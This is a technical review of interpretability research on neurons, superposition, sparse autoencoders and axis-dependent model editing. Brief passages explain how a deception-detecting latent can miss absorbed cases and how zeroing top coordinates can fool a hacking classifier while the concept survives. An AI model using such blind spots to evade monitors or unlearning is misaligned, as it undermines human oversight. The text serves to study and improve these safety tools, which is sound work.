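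Their third finding concerns facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret how the model recalled it. This answers the objection that a distributed fact must be unintelligible, though researchers are still unlikely to find a single neuron that holds the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also use neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

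### How many neurons a token needs

The claim that each token uses few neurons rests mainly on Goodfire's ablations of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. For comparison, quantizing LLaMA-2 7B to 4 bits with QuaRot raised its loss by about 6 percent.

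After a random rotation, the entries of an activation vector are nearly Gaussian, and the largest 7.8 percent of them carry only about 38 percent of the squared length. Setting the rest to zero would remove most of it and probably raise the loss much more than zeroing neurons does. The small rise in loss is therefore evidence that activations have unusual statistics along the neurons' axes. It does not show what the nonzero neurons represent, since superposition also works best when few features are present at a time.

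Goodfire's measurement covered one model and left its shared expert untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, rather than fixing the number of neurons. The table gives their results for dense models, which have no experts.

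| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons that a model needs per token fell with size in all four families, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. The falling share suggests that larger models use their neurons more selectively. The rising number matters to a researcher who wants to account for everything a model does at one token, because 286,000 short descriptions are too many to read.

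Some of the increase may come from larger models' greater capabilities rather than from less orderly neurons. A larger model predicts text better, so it has finer distinctions to preserve. Its loss is also lower, so an allowance of 2.9 percent is smaller in absolute terms. The counts also refer to general text prediction, which combines many computations. Arora and colleagues' circuits could be much smaller because each had to produce only one behavior.

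All these counts also depend on how the researchers choose which neurons to keep. Doubling a gated neuron's activations and halving its output weights does not change what the model computes, but it moves the neuron up in a ranking by raw activation. A ranking that also used the length of each neuron's output vector might yield smaller sets with the same loss. The published counts are therefore better estimates of how many neurons are enough than of how many are necessary.

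For the model that Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons when the count includes the shared expert, which the rule never reduces. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed to 12 percent. Both figures are well above 7.8 percent, but both methods still leave out most neurons.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron can look more specialized than it is because the router chooses which tokens its expert receives. Suppose a neuron responds to any noun, but the router sends its expert only French text. All of its strongest activations will be French nouns, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron is specialized in French. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a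 standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups. Much of the selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens.

They have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the effect may be smaller because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether selectivity comes from the neuron or the router. If the expert never receives English text, "French nouns" correctly describes when the neuron is active in that model. The distinction matters for conclusions about neurons in general, because a dense model has no router to sort its tokens. Cammarata says that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar in his audits. inneratom-ai's planned labeling study, which will test his 90 percent figure, may provide better evidence.

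### Superposition outside the neurons

A model with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use close to their full capacity. One reason is that compression is more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, all 458,752 neurons write to the same 4,096 dimensions.

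Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Neurons already receive some interference when they read from the residual stream. If they shared features too, the errors would add up, and the burden of correcting them would probably outweigh the benefit of sharing. She also cites results from VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active MLP components than there are MLP neurons, whereas one would expect more under superposition.

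Each neuron could have its own concept even if a model stores far more facts than it has neurons, because the model could represent each fact through a combination of neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's traces suggest. There are about 166 million ways to choose 3 neurons out of 1,000. Part of the dispute depends on what counts as a feature. If every fact counts, this is superposition by definition, because there are more features than neurons, but it is not if only the concepts of single neurons count. The other part, which Cammarata considers more important, is the empirical question of whether the facts that share a neuron have something in common.

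*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, treats polysemantic neurons as established by earlier work and does not test that assumption, so it is not evidence against Cammarata's later essay. But the problem it studies would exist even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

Components communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The direct effect of one neuron on a later one is the dot product of the vector that the first adds to the stream and the vector with which the second reads from it. With so few dimensions, most of these products can't be zero, so unrelated neurons end up connected. Such connections are called interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

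The Anthropic researchers looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that predicts the layer's output from its input, and calculated all of the roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

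The size of a connection was a poor guide to whether it helped, because helpful and harmful connections occurred at all sizes. A researcher who read a circuit off the largest weights could easily include accidental connections and miss important ones. Ranking connections by their effect on the model's predictions worked better. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats. The helpful connections that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

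## Sparse autoencoders and the axes they create

Many researchers who gave up on interpreting individual neurons turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns its own directions from the activations, so features do not need to lie along neurons or residual coordinates. But training an SAE creates a new set of axes, the latents, which researchers interpret one at a time, as others do with neurons.

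### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an SAE computes its latents f from an activation vector x and then rebuilds x from them:

latents: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

reconstruction: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The matrix W and the bias c form the encoder. The decoder has a bias b and one direction dᵢ for each latent. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error, the second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Every dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the latents and doubling the lengths of their directions.

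Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons, using between 512 and 131,072 latents. An SAE can recover thousands of latents from 512 numbers only because few latents are active at a time. Stronger methods exist for this problem, but the researchers worried that these methods might recover features the model cannot access.

They had first tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If it fires for two features, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.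 Training a model to predict text can therefore favor polysemantic neurons. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations instead, and its squared-error loss need not favor them in this way.

Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values.

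### From the model's axes to the SAE's own

The loss does not depend on the axes in which the model's activations are written. If a rotation R turns every activation x into Rx, we can replace W with WRᵀ, b with Rb and each dᵢ with Rdᵢ. The encoder then computes WRᵀ(Rx − Rb) = W(x − b), so the latents stay the same. The reconstruction becomes Rx̂, which is as far from Rx as x̂ was from x. Both terms of the loss are unchanged, so every SAE for the original activations has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones. This makes SAEs suitable for the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. However, researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, which does depend on the axes, so training may not find the exact counterpart.

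Rotating the latents changes the loss for the same reason that the penalty in the toy model of incidental polysemanticity privileged its axes. Suppose the SAE has one latent for each of two perpendicular features, and only the first feature is present, with strength 1. The penalty is then 1, before multiplying by λ. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, both latents must be 0.71 to reconstruct the feature, and the penalty is 1.41. A penalty on the squares of the latents would be 1 in both cases, so this rotation would not change it. The rotated dictionary also cannot reconstruct the second feature exactly when it appears alone, because one latent would have to be negative and ReLU only outputs values of zero or more.

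The sparsity penalty and the ReLU therefore give the latents a privileged basis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that these axes are useful for editing a model. They gave the model sentences about one person giving an object to another, and changed its activations so that it named a different recipient. This took fewer edits with SAE latents than with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It also took fewer than with the latents of an autoencoder trained without the penalty.

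However, the penalty favors whatever makes the latents sparse, which may not be what the model uses. If both features are present with strength 1, the penalty is 2 for the aligned dictionary but 1.41 for the turned one, which needs only one latent. A dictionary that combines the features therefore has a lower penalty if they usually occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. The standard loss also does not depend on what later layers do with the activations.

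Researchers who interpret a model with an SAE assume that each latent, rather than each neuron, stands for one concept. Several experiments have tested this assumption.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies it using a task with clear answers, identifying the first letter of a word. One SAE in the study, for Gemma 2 2B, has a latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Both are easy to interpret, but a user who found only the first and ablated it might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need information about which words begin with L.

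Absorption is harder to notice. In the same model, latent 6510 of another SAE seemed to detect words that begin with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085 activated on "short" and its variants instead.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, its activation is (1, 1), while that of another S word is (1, 0). With one latent for each direction, the penalty for "short" is 2. The SAE can instead point the second latent along (0.71, 0.71) and make the first compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for the other S words and 0 for "short". It then still reconstructs both kinds of word perfectly, but the penalty for "short" falls to 1.41 because the latent for "short" has absorbed the information about its first letter.

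Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, even though the features had perpendicular directions and the SAE had enough latents for all four.

They also checked that the language model used the absorbed information. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to detect words beginning with S. Latent 1085 pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, but it was so active on "short" that it contributed about as much in that direction as latent 6510 usually did. Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant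 effect.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are all inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. *Tree SAE* (2026), which is designed to learn hierarchies among features, still uses the first-letter task to measure splitting and absorption.

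A user who looks at the strongest activations of latent 6510 sees only words that begin with S and has no reason to suspect exceptions. The same could happen with a latent for deceptive text. If a common kind of deception had its own latent, the general deception latent might not activate on those cases, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them. To find such gaps, a researcher needs examples chosen because they contain the concept, whether or not the latent activates on them.

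### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A trained model has only one set of neurons, but an SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

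For an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 percent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent. When nine SAEs of the Pythia layer were compared, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs with more latents shared a smaller fraction of them, and TopK SAEs shared a smaller fraction than ReLU SAEs did. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs with fewer latents found more than 90 percent overlap in GPT-2, so the 30 percent figure does not apply to all SAEs.

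Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to identify text that activated it. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A user with only the second SAE would see a list of plausible concepts and no sign that the legal one was missing. Failing to find a latent for a dangerous concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

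An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its latents would change with more training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller sets of Gemma 2 2B activation vectors with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2 percent of the latents matched. With 50 million, reconstruction was nearly as good as with the full data, but only 29 percent matched. They also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will learn the same latents, apart from their order, with enough data, but only if all the best solutions share the same dictionary and training finds one of those solutions.

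Earlier work suggests why some latents vary between seeds. These latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that are reproducible across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore find the same plane, for example, but divide it along different axes. If so, the loss depends only weakly on the choice of axes within the subspace, and describing the whole subspace would be more reliable than describing single latents.

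### Features that need several dimensions

Some features may not correspond to a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places could be two independent features, but a position on a circle can't be split this way because its two coordinates constrain each other.

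An SAE's L1 penalty can favor splitting a circle into separate latents. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Four latents that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct every day, but most days need two of them, and the average penalty is 1.27. A separate latent for each day reduces the penalty to 1. A user of this SAE would see latents for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, each with a clear meaning, but the list would not show that the days form a circle.

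Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers could interpret the shapes of few other groups, so it is unclear how common such features are.

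They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

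It also doesn't show that every point on the circle means something. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved Tuesday's representation toward Monday's, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Moving the representation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

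Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation around the circle at constant speed. The model's output changed slowly near each day's position and quickly in between. Activations from tens of thousands of web page excerpts clustered near the seven days, with none in the gaps between them.

Seven latents may therefore describe the weekdays better than one would expect from the circle, since there seem to be only seven states. But calculating with days also depends on how the states are arranged, which a list of separate latents omits. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can capture such a shape. The dictionary can have a few directions whose combinations include every point on the shape, or it can have latents that each mark a place along it. Either way, a researcher has to examine the latents as a group to recognize the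 shape.

### The geometry each design presupposes

The choice of SAE also determines which concepts can have their own latent. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what several designs assume by identifying which activation vectors can activate a given latent. They also introduced SpaDE, a design whose latents respond according to how close an activation is to learned points called prototypes.

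| Design | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
| TopK | Where it is among the k largest latents | Concepts differ in direction and all need the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near its prototype, compared with the other prototypes | Distance separates the concepts |

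Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. In one test, some clusters lay so close to the origin that no straight line could separate them from the rest. The researchers measured how well each latent detected a concept using F1, which is 1 if the latent finds every example of the concept without false alarms. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but at most about 0.5 on one that no line could separate, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

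In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80 percent of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. With k = 32, it would reconstruct the first three clusters well and the last two poorly. A user who checked only the average error might not notice, and might conclude that the model doesn't represent the missing concepts.

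Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from an image model, using ten classes of object as the concepts. SpaDE had the best single-latent detector for every class. However, the concepts in these experiments were mutually exclusive, which suits a method based on distance. Other concepts can occur together, as in a sarcastic French sentence about cooking. The researchers don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and they warn that it can divide concepts too finely. Comparing several designs on the same activations would show some of what each one misses.

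### Interpretable latents from random networks

Researchers cannot check thousands of latents by hand, so they often rely on automated scores. As with neurons, these scores usually measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where that latent is active. If the scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for an untrained model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

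The control scored close to chance. But in many settings, the random models had description scores and reconstruction errors similar to those of the trained ones. The gap in description scores was wider for small models than for larger ones.

A random network can score well because it still gives each word a consistent representation. If a latent responds only to the word "the", its description will be accurate whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activations were spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and the spread did not grow in the same way.

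The difference in spread suggests that SAEs do learn something from trained models, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude otherwise. But a user cannot tell from a high average score whether the latents describe learned computation or mostly recognize single words. Training another SAE on a randomized version of the same model would provide a baseline, much as random directions do for neurons.

### Direct comparisons with neurons

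Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to compare SAE latents with other directions. They scored the interpretability of 150 directions from each method by correlating their real activations with those that a language model predicted from a description. In the residual stream of Pythia 70M, SAE latents were clearly more interpretable than the original coordinates, random directions and principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared in the last one.

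This comparison used residual coordinates as the original coordinates, and these are a much weaker baseline than neurons. Automated scores also have the weakness that Heap and colleagues found. The comparison between latents and random directions is still informative because both came from the same trained model.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgments from three online experiments with 481 participants, using the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorization rather than an SAE. This method approximates activations as weighted sums of learned directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or the weights.

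For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the activations of the neuron's layer on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or the learned direction, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. The participant had to choose the new image that belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

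In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer from an image's subject alone, for example when only one of the new images showed an animal. The other two experiments therefore used weakly activating images with subjects similar to those of the strongly activating ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
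| ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, similar subjects | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, similar subjects | 77.1 | 81.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With similar subjects, answers for learned directions were more accurate in deeper layers, while accuracy for neurons showed no significant trend. Colin and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much the directions influenced the networks' output. Their influence was about the same as that of the matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly greater in VGG16.

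The choice of units affected which network seemed easier to understand. Participants found ResNet50 more interpretable than VGG16 when they judged learned directions, but not when they judged neurons. ResNet50's learned directions were also spread over more neurons than VGG16's. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign of greater superposition, but directions can be spread over many neurons even when a network has no more features than neurons.

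Participants did well with neurons too, and the advantage of learned directions was only 4 to 9 percentage points. The method also favored clear patterns, because it learned each set of directions from the images that most activated one neuron. This is a good way to test whether a neuron mixes several patterns that a dictionary can separate, but it doesn't show how a dictionary for the whole layer would compare. The experiments also used images from the two extremes of each unit's activation, so they reveal little about the range in between.

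A direction can be easier to interpret than a neuron even without a larger dictionary. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that principal components were significantly more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet, although using them only rotates the axes. Bau and colleagues found that random rotations made a version of AlexNet less interpretable, but the two results are compatible because random directions are a weak baseline.

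*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested real SAE latents from vision transformers by asking people to predict where in a new image a latent would be active. Latents from models trained without labels were consistently harder to interpret than latents from models trained with labels. How easily people can interpret an SAE's latents therefore depends on the model as well as on the SAE.

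## Editing a model one neuron or one weight at a time

Developers sometimes want to change a model's knowledge or behavior, for example to remove its ability to attack computer systems. One approach is to find the few residual coordinates, neurons or weights that matter most for a concept and change only those. This works if most of the concept lies in those few entries, which is true only if the concept is roughly axis-aligned.

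### How much of a concept a few coordinates hold

Take a concept that lies along a random direction in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, and let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The entries of v behave like independent Gaussian numbers with a typical size of 1/64. Suppose an editor selects the largest fraction q of them, which are those more than t standard deviations from zero. With φ as the standard Gaussian density, these entries hold the following share of the squared length:

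share = q + 2t·φ(t)

For the largest 1 percent, t is 2.58 and the share is 0.01 + 0.074, or about 8 percent. For the largest 10 percent, t is 1.64 and the share is 44 percent. The table's last column gives the average share the same edit removes from an unrelated concept along another random direction.

| Coordinates set to zero | Share of the concept removed | Share of an unrelated concept removed |
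|---|---|---|
| 41 (1%) | 8% | 1% |
| 410 (10%) | 44% | 10% |
| 1,823 (45%) | 90% | 45% |
| 3,009 (73%) | 99% | 73% |

An editor who knew v could instead subtract the activation's component along v. This would remove the whole concept and, on average, only 1/4,096 of the squared length of an unrelated concept's vector.

An edit to the top coordinates can still pass a test. Suppose text about hacking adds v to the stream, and a classifier flags any activation whose dot product with v exceeds 0.7. After the editor sets the 410 largest coordinates to zero, the dot product falls from 1 to 0.56 and the classifier stops responding. But the part of v in the other 3,686 coordinates remains, and it is 75 percent as long as v. If every coordinate is equally noisy, a classifier retrained on those coordinates would have 75 percent of the original signal-to-noise ratio. Further training could also let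 the model's later layers use the remaining signal.

When Haider and colleagues zeroed 30 to 50 percent of the residual coordinates to remove one class of text, they damaged other classes too. The arithmetic may explain this, since those coordinates also hold a large share of other concepts.

### Importance scores for single weights

Some methods make the same assumption about weights. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which lets a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. It gives each weight θᵢ an importance Fᵢ and penalizes changes from its value after the old task, θᵢ*:

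importance: Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p / ∂θᵢ)²

penalty: (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an output, so a weight is important if small changes to it strongly affect that probability. The scores are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, which has an entry Fᵢⱼ for every pair of weights. The full penalty would also include the product of the changes in each pair of different weights, multiplied by Fᵢⱼ. For a model with 8 billion weights, the matrix would have 64 quintillion entries, so the method keeps only the diagonal.

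Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, and all four entries of the matrix are 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does not change the output. The penalty for this change is 0 with the full matrix (leaving out the factor λ/2) but 2 with only the diagonal. Raising both weights by 1 gives a penalty of 4 with the full matrix but again 2 with the diagonal. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one measures the sum of the weights and the other the difference, makes the off-diagonal entries zero. The diagonal then gives the correct penalty for every change.

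The error can be much larger in high dimensions. If only one random direction v among 4,096 weights matters, a change of length 1 along v has an effect of 1, while a random change of the same length has an average effect of 1/4,096. The diagonal approximation gives the correct average for random changes, but it puts the effect of the change along v at Σᵢ vᵢ⁴, or about 3/4,096. That is only three times the average effect of a random change, when the true ratio is 4,096. The approximation would be exact if v lay along an axis. The factor of 3 is the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

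In *Rotate your Networks* (2018), Xialei Liu and colleagues tried to find better axes by rotating the weights so that the Fisher matrix was closer to diagonal before applying elastic weight consolidation. Forgetting decreased on several image-classification datasets.

Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same scores for unlearning. It computes each weight's importance for the data to be forgotten and for all the training data. If the first exceeds the second by more than a chosen factor, the method shrinks the weight in proportion to the difference.

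Suppose a model needs one direction in a neuron's 4,096 input weights to process the data to be forgotten. The importance along that direction is 1,000 for those data, while every weight has an importance of 1 for all the training data. The method shrinks a weight only if the ratio of the first importance to the second exceeds 10. If the direction lies along an axis, one weight has a ratio of 1,000, and the method shrinks it to a thousandth of its size. If someone first rotates the residual stream at random, the model computes the same function, but the ratios average 0.24 and the largest is about 4, so the method changes nothing. A lower threshold would select some weights but leave the rest of the direction intact.

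In an MLP layer, each weight connects a neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream, and the choice of those coordinates is arbitrary. A neuron's full vector of input or output weights is therefore a better-justified unit to edit than any single weight.

### Merging models weight by weight

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a model without further training. A popular method, TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the original model's weights from each version's to find what fine-tuning changed, and keeps only the largest changes. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes across versions and averages only those with the same sign as the total, so that opposite changes don't cancel each other.

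The result of TIES depends on the axes. Suppose two models changed a pair of weights by (3, 1) and (1, −2), and TIES keeps all of these changes. The totals are 4 and −1, so TIES averages the positive changes to the first weight, 3 and 1, and keeps only the negative change to the second, −2. The merged change is (2, −2). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same changes are (2.83, −1.41) and (−0.71, −2.12). TIES now gives (2.83, −1.77), which is (3.25, 0.75) on the original axes, so the merged model loses the second model's large change to the second weight. Plain averaging gives (2, −0.5) on either set of axes.

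Versions fine-tuned from one model share its axes, and TIES often works better than plain averaging. Fine-tuning usually relies on Adam, which also works along these axes, so they may suit TIES's vote on signs better than random axes. But the step that keeps only the largest changes also depends on scale. Doubling a gated neuron's ungated input weights and halving its output weights leaves the function the same but doubles the changes to those input weights, so TIES is more likely to keep them.

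Models trained separately don't share axes, as McCann's comparison of residual streams showed, so merging them requires aligning them first. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), Zhang and colleagues rotated the matrices inside attention layers to bring two models' weights closer together before combining them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus and colleagues, 2025) used both rotations and reorderings to align separately trained image transformers and GPT-2 models. A model with weights halfway between those of two aligned models had a loss close to that of the originals. In both papers, comparing weights entry by entry made more sense after the change of basis.

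### Knowledge neurons

Neurons do form a privileged basis, so the arithmetic for random directions may not apply to them. Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts. For each fact, they gave the model several fill-in-the-blank sentences and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. They kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the sentences, which left about four per fact.

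Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 30 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by a similar amount. Dai and colleagues also made preliminary attempts to update and erase facts. They cautioned that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences, and that a model may express a fact less directly, for example when it reasons.

The work inspired the view that MLP weights store facts that researchers can locate and rewrite. Niu and colleagues called this an oversimplification at best in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used the same methods to find and edit neurons for grammatical patterns, such as whether "this" or "these" comes before a noun. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the neurons store a fact, since they may hold a pattern that makes a particular word more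 likely. Editing one statement of a fact also often left equivalent statements unchanged.

Causing little damage to other knowledge is also poor evidence that an editing method has found the right neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared several ways to choose neurons in a model that processes images and text. An earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge but was worse at suppressing the target, which suggests the neurons it chose were not strongly related to any particular fact. Neurons chosen partly by how their activations differed between inputs gave better results.

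Later measurements suggest that four neurons are too few to remove most facts. Shone and Dunlap traced 18 facts in their first study. Removing 15 of them took between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about their two studies. When the researchers altered the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. That answer fits the information that remained.

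Even 273 neurons are only 0.06 percent of the roughly 460,000 in the model, whereas removing 90 percent of a random direction from the residual stream takes 45 percent of the stream's coordinates. These figures measure different outcomes, so they are only weak evidence that neurons are much better units for editing. A neuron that contributes to one fact may also contribute to others. For example, the same neuron promotes "John" for both a password cracker and the fourth Gospel, so removing it to make the model forget the password cracker would also weaken its answer about the Gospel.

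### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Researchers can also use neurons without deleting them. *ExpertLens* uses a method from steering research to identify the neurons responsible for a concept such as "cat". Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. The resulting representations were stable across models and datasets and closely matched how people relate concepts.

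In their second study, Shone and Dunlap compared single neurons with tools that require training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output into scores for tokens. They then detected harmful text using only the chosen neurons' activations. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

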